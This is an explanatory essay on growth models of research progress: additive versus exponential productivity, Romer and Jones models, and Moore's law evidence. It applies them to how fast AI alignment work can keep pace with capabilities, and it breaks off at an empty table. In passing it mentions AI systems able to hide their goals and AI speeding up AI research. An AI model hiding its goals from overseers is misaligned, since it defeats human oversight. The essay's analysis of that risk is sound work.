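# Does research progress add or multiply? Models of research productivity and the pace of AI alignment work

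## What it means for research gains to add or to multiply

A model of research progress predicts how fast knowledge grows, given how much researchers already know and how much effort they put in. Economists developed such models to explain why living standards keep rising. More recently, people who study AI have used the same equations to ask what happens when AI systems start to do AI research. In some models, each advance adds a fixed amount to what people know, and past discoveries make the next one no larger and no easier to reach. In others, each advance makes later ones larger or quicker to find.

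Which kind of model fits matters a good deal for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Capabilities research makes the systems able to do more. The order in which the two fields produce results matters because a reliable test for hidden goals is worth little if it arrives years after the first system that can hide them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that using AI to speed up AI research would probably favour the processes that create risk over those that reduce it. Capabilities might pull ahead of safety research, deliberation inside AI companies and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would also leave no chance to learn from the failures of moderately powerful systems.

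A reader commenting on the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives one reason to expect such an imbalance. The reader argues that developers can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, while alignment rests on human judgement, which may be faulty. A capabilities project that fails can also start again. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but if it holds, the two fields may follow different models, and an estimate for one may be misleading for the other.

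### Levels, rates and doubling times

A stands for the stock of knowledge, meaning the level that research has reached on some stated measure. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), the economist Paul Romer uses A for the number of designs that inventors have produced for new goods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses A for algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computation to train a system of a given ability.

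The rate of change of A is the amount it gains per period, in A's own units. The growth rate is that gain divided by A, expressed as a percentage. The doubling time is how long A takes to double, which is the time elapsed divided by the number of doublings in it. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time that developers needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings of A in seven years, or one roughly every nine months on average.

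Suppose two research fields both start at A = 100 and make one advance a year. Each advance adds 10 to A in the first field and multiplies A by 1.1 in the second. After one year, A is 110 in both. After three years it is 130 in the first and 133 in the second, a gap that a little measurement noise would hide. After ten years it is 200 and about 259, and after fifty years it is 600 and about 11,700.

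The additive field gains 10 every year, so its growth rate falls from 10 percent at the start to 5 percent when A is 200 and under 2 percent when A is 600. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before: ten years, then twenty, then forty. The multiplying field grows at 10 percent throughout and doubles every little over seven years. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) describes the difference by the expected size of the next step, which is constant in the additive case and proportional to the current level in the multiplying case.

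Researchers have claimed to find both patterns in practice. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) finds that American total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) grew additively after the Second World War. It rose each year by about 2.45 percent of its 1947 value, rather than 2.45 percent of its current value.

Research gains can multiply because advances get larger, or because advances of the same size arrive more often. In Romer's model, they arrive more often. Every new design counts the same, but an engineer today produces more designs than an equally educated engineer did a hundred years ago, because today's engineer can draw on all the designs invented in between.

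### One equation for the whole range

Adding a constant and multiplying by a constant are two points on a longer scale, and a single equation covers the scale:

rate of progress = k × A^m

Here k reflects the amount of research effort, which is held fixed for now. The feedback exponent m sets how strongly existing knowledge speeds up further research. Ord, who writes r for the exponent, takes this family of models as the standard way to model AI systems that improve AI. Groth, Koch and Steger had earlier worked through most of the same curves for whole economies in *When economic growth is less than exponential* (2010).

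When m is 0, A drops out of the equation, because any number to the power 0 is 1. Progress is then additive. When m lies between 0 and 1, knowledge helps, but less than proportionally: with m at one half, doubling A raises the rate of progress by about 41 percent. When m is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the rate, and A grows exponentially. Above 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate, so even the percentage growth rate keeps climbing. (A negative m is possible too. Each gain is then smaller than the last, as if the field were running out of things to find.)

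Every case in the table below starts at A = 100, with progress running at 10 a year. The figures come from Groth and colleagues' general solution, which in the notation used here is A(t) = A₀ × [1 + (1 − m)gt]^(1/(1 − m)), where A₀ is the starting level, g the starting growth rate and t the time elapsed. For m = 1, the formula becomes the ordinary exponential.

| m | How A grows | Each doubling takes, compared with the one before | A after 10 years | A after 50 years |
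|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Along a straight line | Twice as long | 200 | 600 |
| ½ | As a quadratic curve | About 1.4 times as long | 225 | 1,225 |
| 1 | Exponentially | Equally long | 272 | About 14,800 |
| 1½ | Faster than exponentially | About 0.7 times as long | 400 | No value: the curve becomes vertical at year 20 |

(The exponential case reaches 272 after ten years, and not the 259 of the earlier example, because the equation compounds continuously instead of once a year.)

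Comparing doubling times explains the strange entry at the bottom right. When m is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When m is above 1, each takes less time, and if the times shrink by a constant factor, they add up to a finite total. With m = 2, for instance, the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half years, and the one after that fifteen months, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. He says the usual view is that the equation stops matching reality before the curve turns vertical. It might still fit well over a large range of A before then.

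In every case in the table, A rises without limit, even where its growth rate falls towards zero. In the additive field, it passes 1,000 in year 90 but doesn't pass 10,000 until year 990. Groth and colleagues complain that economists often treat any growth slower than exponential as stagnation.

Economists use "linear" for both positions in this dispute, m = 0 and m = 1. When Philippon writes that productivity growth is linear, he means that productivity plotted against time is a straight line, which is m = 0. When Romer writes of "linearity in A", he means m = 1. That case is also called linear feedback, because the rate of progress plotted against A is a straight line. The rate is proportional to A, so A itself grows exponentially over time.

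The shape of a curve also isn't enough to determine the exponent, because in practice k does not stay fixed. Research effort (R) can grow as more people join a field or as AI systems take on more of its work. If effort grows exponentially, A can grow exponentially too, even if m is 0. Exponential growth in the data may therefore come from existing knowledge speeding up further research, or only from growth in research effort. Fuller versions of the equation separate the two, with one parameter for how much researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and another for how much harder ideas get to find.

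Economists usually state the strength of such effects as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that a one percent change in an input causes while the other inputs stay the same. For a power of A, the elasticity is the exponent, so m is the elasticity of the rate of progress with respect to A. The dividing line is 1 because the growth rate is the rate of progress divided by A. If m is one half and A rises by 1 percent, the rate of progress rises by only about half a percent, so the growth rate falls. If m is exactly 1, both rise by the same percentage and the growth rate stays the same.

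When the elasticity is above 1, the rate of progress grows proportionally faster than the level, A. Cunningham and colleagues call the result self-sustaining acceleration, which means that growth in A keeps speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing hardware, stay constant. Their test requires counting every way A affects later progress, including by improving AI systems that then do research. They also point out that the elasticity may change over time, so the acceleration may not remain self-sustaining.

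### Three questions that share one name

So far, "additive or multiplicative" has referred to whether gains scale with what researchers already know. In debates about AI and alignment, it can also refer to whether human and AI effort combine as a sum or as a product. Sometimes the debate is really about whether the problem is a fixed amount of work that enough total effort is bound to finish. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

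In a jigsaw puzzle, gains scale with progress, but the contributions of two people roughly add. A thousand-piece puzzle is a fixed amount of work that ends when the last piece is in place. Each piece placed makes the next one easier to place, because there are more edges to match and fewer pieces left to search through. If one person places forty pieces an hour and another places sixty, together they place about a hundred.

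Now suppose one player is blindfolded and the other can call out instructions but not touch the pieces. Without instructions, the blindfolded player gets nowhere, however nimble their fingers, but with good instructions, every gain in nimbleness helps. The players' contributions have changed from something like a sum to something like a product. The answers to the other two questions haven't changed, because the puzzle is as large as before and the finished part helps just as much.

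Inputs are substitutes when one can replace the other, and complements when a shortage of one limits what the other can do. Romer's examples are trucks and trains for substitutes, and computers and communications networks for complements. The difference becomes very large when one input is plentiful. Suppose humans supply 10 units of research effort and AI systems supply 1,000. Doubling the human effort raises the total from 1,010 to 1,020, or about 1 percent, if the two add, and from 10,000 to 20,000 if they multiply.

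Even when AI and human effort multiply, ten times as much AI effort makes up for having only a tenth as much human effort. In more restrictive cases, the scarcer input limits progress, and adding more of the other achieves nothing. Cunningham and colleagues describe how human labour could become this kind of bottleneck if AI agents can help with some parts of the research process but not others.

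*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 forum post, applies a version of these terms to alignment. In its additive picture, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research. Humans do some of it, AI systems do more, and the total has to reach the amount needed. In its multiplicative picture, humans become something like research managers, and the better they understand the subject, the more useful work they can get out of the AI.

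The additive picture in the post combines two independent assumptions, that efforts sum and that the amount of work is fixed. Someone could accept that the amount of work is fixed and still think that human and AI effort multiply, as with the blindfolded player. Neither picture implies a particular value of m. Someone could also agree with Philippon that knowledge grows by constant increments and believe that AI is nearly useless without expert direction. Their view would be additive in the sense used in growth economics and multiplicative in the forum's sense.

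A fixed amount of work also has to be measured in some unit. The jigsaw has a fixed number of pieces, but the later pieces take less time to place. Likewise, we could know the level of A at which alignment is solved without knowing how much effort or time it would take to get there. In the two fields that began at 100, a target of 200 takes ten years if advances add and eight if they multiply, so the choice of model hardly matters for a problem that is nearly solved. A target of 1,000 takes ninety years in the additive field and twenty-five in the other. There may also be no such level, if each generation of AI systems brings failures that earlier generations were too limited to have. Alignment research would then have to keep up with the new failures, and its growth rate relative to that of capabilities would matter more than any total.

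## The case that progress adds

The evidence for additive progress comes mainly from the productivity of whole economies. In *Additive Growth* (2022, revised 2023), Philippon, an economist at New York University, argues that economists have fitted the wrong curve to productivity since the 1950s. In his view, new ideas add to the stock of knowledge without multiplying it, so m is 0 in the notation used here.

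### Productivity as a remainder

Philippon measures A by total factor productivity, or TFP, which nobody can observe directly. Economists assume an equation for how an economy produces output, usually this one:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

Here Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and α sets how much capital and labour each count. Philippon's main data series uses 0.3 for α. With estimates of Y, K and L, economists can solve for A, so TFP is the part of output that capital and labour don't account for. In a worked example in *Backward Growth Accounting* (2025), output grows by 5 percent. Extra labour accounts for 0.67 percentage points of that and extra capital for 1.98. The remaining 2.35 points, nearly half, count as growth in TFP.

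Since the economist Robert Solow's work in the 1950s, nearly all growth models have assumed that TFP grows exponentially, from A to A × e^(gt) after t years. In Philippon's alternative, it grows to A + bt, where b is the constant yearly gain.

Additive and multiplicative growth are almost impossible to tell apart over a few years. Philippon calculates that with growth of 2 percent a year and measurement noise of 1 percent, the two paths take about ten years to move two standard deviations apart. Both also tend to fit past data well, so he judges them by how well they forecast data not used in the fit.

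### Forecasting American productivity

Philippon fits an exponential model and an additive model to American productivity data from 1947 to 1983, then extends both to 2019. The additive forecast is close to what happened, while the exponential one is much too high. Economists who expect exponential growth see a puzzling productivity slowdown in these years. On the additive view, there was no slowdown to explain, because a constant gain is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

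The result might depend on starting in 1983, so Philippon repeats the exercise year by year. He updates the estimate of each model's trend every year, giving recent years more weight, and uses it to forecast TFP ten or twenty years ahead. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) as a percentage of average TFP over the period.

| Data | Years ahead | Additive model | Exponential model |
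|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1947–2019 | 10 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| United States, 1947–2019 | 20 | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| United States, 1890–2019 | 10 | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| United States, 1890–2019 | 20 | 14.5 | 20.9 |
| Average of 23 countries, 1950–2019 | 10 | 10.2 | 16.2 |

To test whether chance could produce a lead like this, Philippon simulated 5,000 histories of 73 years each, in which growth was exponential and as volatile as in postwar America. The additive model forecast slightly better in a quarter of them. But it led by 1.5 percentage points, roughly its actual lead at ten years, in only 2 percent of the histories, or 4 percent of those that included a slowdown. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence against steady exponential growth.

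The additive model forecast better in all 23 of the other countries, but these are not 23 independent trials. Many of the countries were catching up with the United States after 1950, and growth in such countries tends to slow as the gap closes, whatever happens at the frontier. Philippon himself suggests that straight-line growth in countries behind the frontier may reflect how fast they can put ideas into use rather than how fast new ideas arrive.

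The yearly gain is also not constant everywhere. As a share of American TFP in 1947, the euro area's yearly gain fell from 3.7 percent before 1991 to 1.6 percent afterwards, and Japan's fell from 2.9 to 1.2 percent. America's rose from 2.3 to 2.7 percent. The additive model accounts for the American slowdown but not the European and Japanese ones.

### Lines that get steeper

Over a longer period, a single straight line doesn't fit even American data. The yearly gain jumped around 1930, and a statistical test puts the date at 1933. Philippon has no TFP figures for the centuries before 1890, so he builds a substitute from British GDP per head, on what he calls "heroic assumptions" such as constant working hours per person. He finds two more breaks, around 1650 and 1830. TFP, scaled to equal 1 in 1930, stayed near 0.3 until 1650, then rose by 0.00105 a year until 1830, 0.0046 a year until 1930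 and 0.0418 a year after that.

The last jump probably looks bigger than it was. Philippon's series switches from Britain to the United States in 1930, when the slope changes most. In American data alone, Jones and colleagues estimate that the yearly gain rose from about 2 percent of the 1890 level to about 7 percent, a 3.5-fold increase, compared with a ninefold increase in the combined series.

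A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can approximate an exponential curve or even faster growth. The Roots of Progress, in *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, points out that growth has sped up over the very long run, so the breaks between lines ought to become larger and closer together. It adds that Philippon's account of the breaks doesn't explain why they would.

In that account, each year brings at most a 1 percent chance of a new general purpose technology, an invention like electricity that many industries can build on. When one arrives, it resets the yearly gain to some share of A's level at that time. Growth would always be additive if the chance were zero, and exponential if it were 100 percent.

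But growth in this model is also exponential over long enough periods, even if breaks are rare. Suppose a break comes every hundred years and resets the yearly gain to 2 percent of the current level. A hundred such gains add up to twice the starting level, so A triples each century. It grows linearly within each century but exponentially across centuries, at an average of about 1.1 percent a year. In Philippon's estimates, the yearly gain set at each break has risen as a share of the current level, from about a third of 1 percent in 1650 to just under 1 percent in 1830 and over 4 percent in 1930. Three breaks are too few to establish a pattern, but the historical evidence supports additive progress over decades and not over centuries.

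The possibility of another break also weakens one of Philippon's practical arguments. He compares two forecasts of American GDP in 2060, holding population constant. The exponential model predicts 2 times the 2020 level, with a range from 1.6 to 2.6, and the additive model predicts 1.59 times, with a range from 1.42 to 1.76. He considers the additive model's narrower range more useful. But that range leaves out the possibility of a break, and if the chance of one is 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in those forty years is about one in three.

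### What "conditionally additive" adds

A forum post titled *Report likelihood ratios* criticised the 2022 version for never calculating how probable each model makes the data. Philippon's 2023 revision does this with Bayesian model comparison, which gives each model a starting probability and then raises or lowers it according to how well the model predicted the data. With the full American series, the probability of the additive model went to 1 at every forecast horizon except the one-year horizon, whatever its starting probability. With only Solow's data, from 1909 to 1949, the probabilities hardly changed, so his choice of an exponential model was reasonable at the time.

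Jones, Philippon and their colleagues explain in a 2026 paper why a probability of 1 should not be taken at face value. The standard method assumes that one of the two models is exactly right and that the noise follows a normal distribution. Under those assumptions, ordinary bad luck in noisy data can look like odds of 20 to 1. They use a more cautious version that counts each difference in forecast accuracy a quarter as strongly, and they give the exponential model a 90 percent starting probability. The additive model's probability stays near 10 percent until about the 1970s, then climbs close to 100 percent, apart from a dip in the 2000s.

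The July 2026 version by Jones and colleagues calls American TFP growth "conditionally additive". In the models of their February draft, both b and g can drift from year to year. Given the current trend, next year's expected gain in the additive model equals that trend, and a higher level of A does not raise it. The trend may still change later for other reasons. This claim is weaker than the claim that TFP follows one straight line forever, so the 1930s no longer contradict it.

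The new paper also tests whether the additive model does better only because it is more flexible. When the trends change in sudden breaks instead of drifting, the additive model still outperforms the exponential one with the same number of breaks, and even with fewer. The exponential model might also do worse because it makes the wrong assumption about noise. In the 2022 version, the volatility of American growth rates falls from 4.9 percent before the Second World War to 1.5 percent after it, while the volatility of yearly gains barely changes. A model with constant percentage noise would do badly on such data even if its trend were right. Jones and colleagues let the volatility change over time in both models, and the additive one still does better.

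Even so, rejecting m = 1 does not establish m = 0. Jones and colleagues say they can reject strong upward curvature, but not some models with weaker curvature. Suppose TFP starts at 1 and gains 0.025 a year, as in postwar America. It reaches 1.5 after 20 years, 2 after 40 and 2.8 after 72. With m at one half and initial growth of 2 percent, it reaches 1.44, 1.96 and 2.96. These two paths would be hard to tell apart in noisy data, although knowledge helps later research a good deal in the second and not at all in the first.

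Jones and colleagues also look at professional forecasts, on the grounds that forecasters have more reason than theorists to be accurate. They convert ten-year forecasts of labour productivity from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, made between 1992 and 2022, into forecasts of TFP. The converted forecasts match the additive model with a probability close to 1. Forecasts by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers also match it, except for the optimistic forecasts for 2017 to 2021. Between 2010 and 2020, the additive model was more accurate than either group of forecasters.

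The forecasts are weaker evidence for additive growth than they seem. At 1 percent a year, a decade of growth comes to 10.5 percent if it compounds and 10 percent if it is linear, a difference too small to show which curve a forecaster has in mind. The forecasts mostly show that forecasters lowered their expectations after growth slowed, which someone who believes in exponential growth with a changing rate would also do.

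The international results are broadly similar to those of 2023. On data for 1950 to 2022, the additive model forecasts better in almost all 23 countries. The exception in the text of the February draft is Ireland, where GDP is a poor guide to national income, but in the draft's table of forecast errors it is Greece. TFP in South Korea and Taiwan also rose in roughly straight lines during their decades of rapid growth. China's record is ambiguous, with a break around 1980 and a further acceleration after 2000.

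*Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (Lange, Pütz and Kopp, 2016) had already cast doubt on exponential growth, using GDP per head in 18 countries. Its result is related but not a replication, because GDP per head should curve upwards if TFP rises in a straight line. Higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital.

### Whether productivity measures knowledge

*Report likelihood ratios* also argues that economists are wrong to use TFP as a stand-in for technology. TFP is a remainder, so it includes every error in measuring output, capital and labour, and everything that the equation omits. It also excludes any discovery that nobody has put to use yet.

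The additive result depends partly on how economists count education. They can count a better-educated worker as more labour, or they can count only hours and let the benefit of education appear in TFP. Philippon finds that American TFP follows a straight line if only hours count. If education counts as labour, TFP in later years grows more slowly than even a straight line implies.

The value of m also depends on how the equation uses A. In many growth models, A multiplies labour alone instead of all output. Philippon notes that this choice makes no difference to the theory but does matter for the data, because a straight line in one version is a curve in the other. With α at 0.3, the A that multiplies labour is ordinary TFP raised to the power of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If TFP has an m of 0, this version has an m of 0.3, even though both describe the same economy.

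Philippon responds to doubts about measurement by also using the additive model to forecast labour productivity, which can be measured without estimating the capital stock. From data up to 1983, the model correctly predicts the gentle upward curve in output per hour, while the exponential model's forecast is again too high. This makes it less likely that errors in measuring capital produced the result, though output per hour is still not a measure of knowledge.

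### More researchers, the same gains

In models like Romer's, growth is exponential because the supply of new ideas is proportional to the number of existing ones. Philippon sees no particular reason to assume this proportionality. He argues that if ideas occur to people, the supply should depend on how many people there are rather than on how many ideas already exist.

He supports this with a thought experiment in which the American acceleration of the 1930s comes twenty years earlier. If growth is exponential, the head start grows along with everything else, and GDP in 2020 would have been about twice as high, which he finds wildly implausible. If growth is additive, GDP would have been about 15 percent higher. Even if he is right that the first figure is absurd, the second need not be correct, because a head start also shrinks as a percentage over time when m is between 0 and 1.

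The most serious problem for the claim that m is 0 is that the number of researchers has grown enormously since the war, as Bloom and colleagues documented in 2020, yet the yearly gain in American TFP has stayed roughly the same. If ideas occur to people, more researchers should produce larger gains. In an equation that includes research effort R, the rate of progress is proportional to R × A^m. If R rises while the rate stays constant, A^m must be falling, so m is negative and each researcher achieves less as knowledge grows. For instance, if effort quadrupled while A doubled, m would be −2.

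Philippon concludes that m is 0, and Jones and colleagues conclude that it is close to zero for the economy as a whole. For either conclusion to hold, the effort that matters must have stayed about constant. They give reason to distrust the measured increase in effort, since formal research spending captures only a fraction of innovative activity and figures from before the Second World War are mostly missing. This makes the growth in effort uncertain, but it doesn't show that effort stayed constant. In Philippon's own theoretical model, gains can stay constant while research spending rises, if ideas become more expensive to develop and successful ones become more valuable.

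Both papers acknowledge that additive growth does not by itself solve the puzzle of falling research productivity. The puzzle is about how researchers and money turn into ideas, and the papers test only the path of TFP. A straight line in TFP could come from constant research effort with m at 0, or from growing effort as ideas get harder to find. These two explanations imply very different results from a sudden increase in research effort.

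### From a whole economy to one field

An economy-wide figure also combines thousands of fields, which may not grow the way their total does. For example, a new technology might appear every ten years, improve exponentially for a decade and then stop improving, with each one adding the same amount to national output. Progress within each field would multiply while it lasted, but the total would rise by the same amount every decade, which is roughly a straight line over the long run. Conversely, if each field advances in a straight line but new fields keep opening, the total curves upwards.

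Some fields progress faster than others. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) notes that algorithms improve much faster in specific computing applications than in the economy overall. Jones and colleagues likewise say that their estimate of m applies to the aggregate and need not hold for individual firms.

TFP is an especially uninformative measure of progress in a field like alignment research. The field is tiny compared with the economy, so its progress could double every year without a visible effect on TFP. TFP also counts only what raises output. A test that stops a company from releasing a dangerous system might be very valuable and still lower measured output that year.

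Philippon's results give a reason not to assume exponential progress in a field just because an exponential curve fits its past. His method applies to other fields better than his estimate of m does. In a field that advances by 50 percent a year, with measurement noise of 10 percent, the additive and exponential paths would be two standard deviations apart after little more than a year, instead of ten years. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to estimate how research inputs turn into ideas, with case studies that range from TFP to software. To apply such methods to a single field, researchers need a consistent measure of its progress and a record of the effort that went into it.

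## The case that progress multiplies, and what linear feedback requires

Philippon looks for the curve that fits the path of productivity. Economists who think that progress multiplies usually start instead with how people produce ideas. They point out that any number of people can use an idea at the same time, which isn't true of a machine or a worker.

### Why a design is not like a machine

Romer calls goods of this kind nonrival. He imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory that makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and a second set of workers, but it can reuse the design. If it also doubles the engineering time and this produces a 30-megabyte drive, the firm makes three times as much storage from twice the inputs.

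Copying a design takes almost no work, and the design can outlive its inventor. Teaching a second person to add, by contrast, takes as much work as teaching the first, and each person's skill is lost when they die. The stock of designs can therefore keep growing, but one person can learn only so much in a lifetime.

Designs help other inventors as well as manufacturers. The owner of a patent on a widget can stop other firms from making widgets, but can't stop a rival from reading the patent and learning something that helps design what Romer calls a "wodget". Every researcher can therefore use all of A at the same time, however many researchers there are.

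This explains why existing knowledge can help every researcher, but not how much it helps. A larger library can be open to everyone and still speed up their work only a little. To get exponential growth, Romer needs a further assumption about how strongly A affects research.

### From steady effort to exponential growth

He assumes that research output is proportional both to the effort that goes into research and to the stock of existing designs:

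rate of progress = δ × R × A

Here δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive researchers are, and R is research effort, which Romer measures by researchers' education and training. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ × R, which doesn't depend on how much researchers already know. If R is constant, A grows exponentially, and after t years it is A₀ × e^(δRt).

With 100 researchers and δ at 0.0002, for example, A grows by 2 percent a year and doubles about every 35 years. Increasing the number of researchers to 200 raises the growth rate to 4 percent a year and shortens the doubling time to about 17 years.

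Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt reached the same result in 1992 with a different model. In their model, a given number of researchers makes advances at the same average rate however much knowledge has accumulated, and each advance multiplies productivity by a fixed factor. Suppose the factor is 1.01 and researchers make two advances a year. After t years, A is A₀ × 1.01^(2t), so it again grows about 2 percent a year. An advance adds 1 unit when A is 100 and 10 units when A is 1,000.

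Many later models also define an idea as something that raises productivity by a certain percentage. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) adopt this definition in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* and cite some evidence for it. Patent statistics for most of the twentieth century fit the view that a steady flow of ideas produces steady exponential growth. But they admit that the definition is mainly convenient. Nobody knows how to count ideas, so economists choose a unit that makes the equations simple.

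In both models, a permanent increase in the number of researchers permanently raises the growth rate. A government that permanently doubled the research workforce would permanently double the growth rate. This makes the models attractive to anyone interested in research policy, and also easy to test.

### Why economists call it a knife-edge

With human researchers, this kind of growth depends on three conditions. First, every addition to knowledge has to make later research proportionally more productive, so that doubling A doubles what a researcher can achieve. Second, proportional gains must not get harder, so going from 1,000 to 1,100 takes no more work than going from 100 to 110 did. Third, research effort has to stay constant, because if the workforce keeps growing, so does the growth rate.

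In practice, it is hard to separate how much existing knowledge helps researchers from how much harder the remaining problems are. A chemist today has better instruments than a chemist in 1900 but also faces harder questions. Data on progress and effort show only the net effect, the feedback exponent m. Linear feedback requires m to be exactly 1.

Romer assumed linear feedback and didn't claim to have shown it. He wrote that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If knowledge helped research less than proportionally, skilled people would gradually leave research for manufacturing, where the value of their work would still rise with A, and growth would slow. He chose an exponent of 1 partly to simplify the algebra and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking. He thought that whether they would shrink later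 was an empirical question.

Like many economists, Cunningham and colleagues call an exponent of exactly 1 a knife-edge, because even the slightest departure from it leads to a different kind of growth. If a field starts out growing at 2 percent a year, its growth rate halves over 500 years when m is 0.9 and becomes infinite in year 500 when m is 1.1.

For a whole economy, small departures from m = 1 may not matter for a long time. After a century, A is 6.2 times its starting level if m is 0.9, 7.4 times if m is 1, and 9.3 times if m is 1.1. In a field that starts out growing at 50 percent a year, the same differences matter much sooner. By year 20, the field's growth rate has halved if m is 0.9, while A has become infinite if m is 1.1.

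If m could just as easily have been any other number, it would be a strange coincidence for it to be exactly 1. Ord is wary of this argument. It assumes that progress depends on some power of A, then treats that power as if it were chosen at random. Sometimes there is a reason for an exponent of 1. Bacteria with plenty of food multiply at a constant rate because each cell divides on its own, so twice as many cells produce twice as many new ones. But ideas don't reproduce unaided, so it's harder to see why research should have the same exponent.

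### Jones's objection

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones pointed out that the third condition, a steady number of researchers, had not held. The number had grown enormously. In Romer's model, economic growth should have accelerated to match, but American GDP per head had grown at a fairly stable rate since 1870.

Jones proposed a more general equation, which most later work uses. In the notation used here, it is:

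rate of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

The duplication parameter λ (lambda) sets how much progress speeds up when more people work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is one half, doubling the number raises the rate by only about 41 percent, because researchers repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes".

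The difficulty parameter β (beta) sets how quickly proportional gains get harder as A rises. Economists call this effect "fishing out", because the easy fish in a pond are caught first. The feedback exponent m equals 1 − β. Romer's model is the special case where λ = 1 and β = 0.

Dividing by A again gives the growth rate, which is now δ × R^λ / A^β. More effort raises it, and more accumulated knowledge lowers it. Growth is steady only if the two effects cancel out, so R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. That happens when

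growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. If r is one half, a research workforce that grows by 4 percent a year makes A grow by 2 percent a year. When effort grows at a constant rate, r is also the number of times A doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Jones's equation therefore allows exponential growth in A, but for a different reason. A constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever in Romer's model, but in Jones's the growth rate falls towards zero whenever β is above 0, although A itself keeps rising. In Jones's model, a permanent research subsidy raises the growth rate only temporarily, but leaves A permanently higher than it would have been.

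Jones also suggested why the number of researchers kept growing. In Ord's summary, better technology allowed the population to grow exponentially, and the larger population then sustained exponential progress in technology. On this account, knowledge feeds back into research by increasing the number of researchers rather than the productivity of each. The same loop could run much faster if AI systems did the research, because better technology would then directly increase the researchers' number or ability.

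Long-run trends can determine r without determining λ and β separately. If A grows half as fast as effort for many decades, r is about one half. That could be because researchers rarely duplicate each other's work and ideas quickly get harder to find (λ = 1, β = 2), or because they duplicate a lot and ideas get harder to find slowly (λ = 0.5, β = 1). A sudden doubling of the workforce would at first double the rate of progress in the first case but raise it by only 41 percent in the second.

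### Moore's law

Defenders of Romer-style models answered Jones by arguing that as an economy grows, it also makes more kinds of products. If the number of researchers and the number of products both rise tenfold, the number of researchers working on each product stays the same. Research on any one product could then be as productive as ever, but this would not show in national totals.

Jones, Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb therefore examined individual products. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of A divided by research effort, a ratio that is constant in Romer's model. They tested whether it is also constant for computer chips, crops, medical treatments and individual companies.

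The best-known case that Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) study is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That is a continuously compounded growth rate of about 35 percent a year, which they treat as constant from 1971 to 2014. They report that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If research productivity had stayed constant, chip density would have been growing 18 times as fast by 2014.

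To measure effort, the authors collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment worldwide. They divided the total by the wage of highly educated workers to get an "effective number of researchers", the number the money could have hired. Many of the firms also do research on other things, so the authors used patents to estimate how much of their spending went on chips. Semiconductors made up 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8 percent in 2010.

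Research effort per doubling rises however firms' spending is counted, but the size of the increase depends on the method. Adjusting every firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents gives an 8-fold increase. Counting all the research of specialised chip firms, but giving less weight to conglomerates and makers of memory chips, gives a 26-fold increase. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold increase, but this is a poor measure of the difficulty of making better chips, because Intel accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971 and has grown enormously since.

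Missing data from early firms would exaggerate the rise in effort, so the authors took care to include now little-known companies such as Fairchild. For missing data alone to produce even the 8-fold rise, seven eighths of the early spending would have to be missing. Discoveries borrowed from other fields can't explain the decline in research productivity, because they would make chip companies' research look more productive than it was. For example, a result in materials science might improve chips at no cost to those companies.

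Chip density doubled more than 21 times over those 43 years, so the 18-fold increase in research effort means that each doubling took only about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If λ is 1, this makes β about 0.2, m about 0.8 and r about 5. Chips come closer to linear feedback than almost anything else in the paper.

### Outside the chip industry

For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. By this measure, effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 percent a year. TFP growth fell by less than half over the same period. Together, the two changes mean research productivity fell 41-fold.

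This economy-wide figure also answers a possible objection to the case studies. Perhaps every technology runs into diminishing returns, but people keep inventing new ones, such as electricity after steam and semiconductors after electricity. If the new technologies fully made up for the diminishing returns in old ones, research productivity would fall within each technology but not in the whole economy.

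The paper finds similar declines in most other areas. Research productivity falls by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also falls in more than 85 percent of the US-listed companies sampled, by about 10 percent a year on average.

These annual rates are poor guides to how quickly ideas get harder to find, because A rises faster in some fields than in others. Estimating β requires comparing the fall in research productivity with the rise in A. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports estimates of β for two alternative wage series. The table uses the series that adds 1 percent a year to wage growth, in case graduates have become less talented on average as more people go to college. The last two columns are calculated from β, with λ set to 1.

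| What stands for A | Yearly change in research productivity | β | m | Effort needed for the same percentage growth after A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
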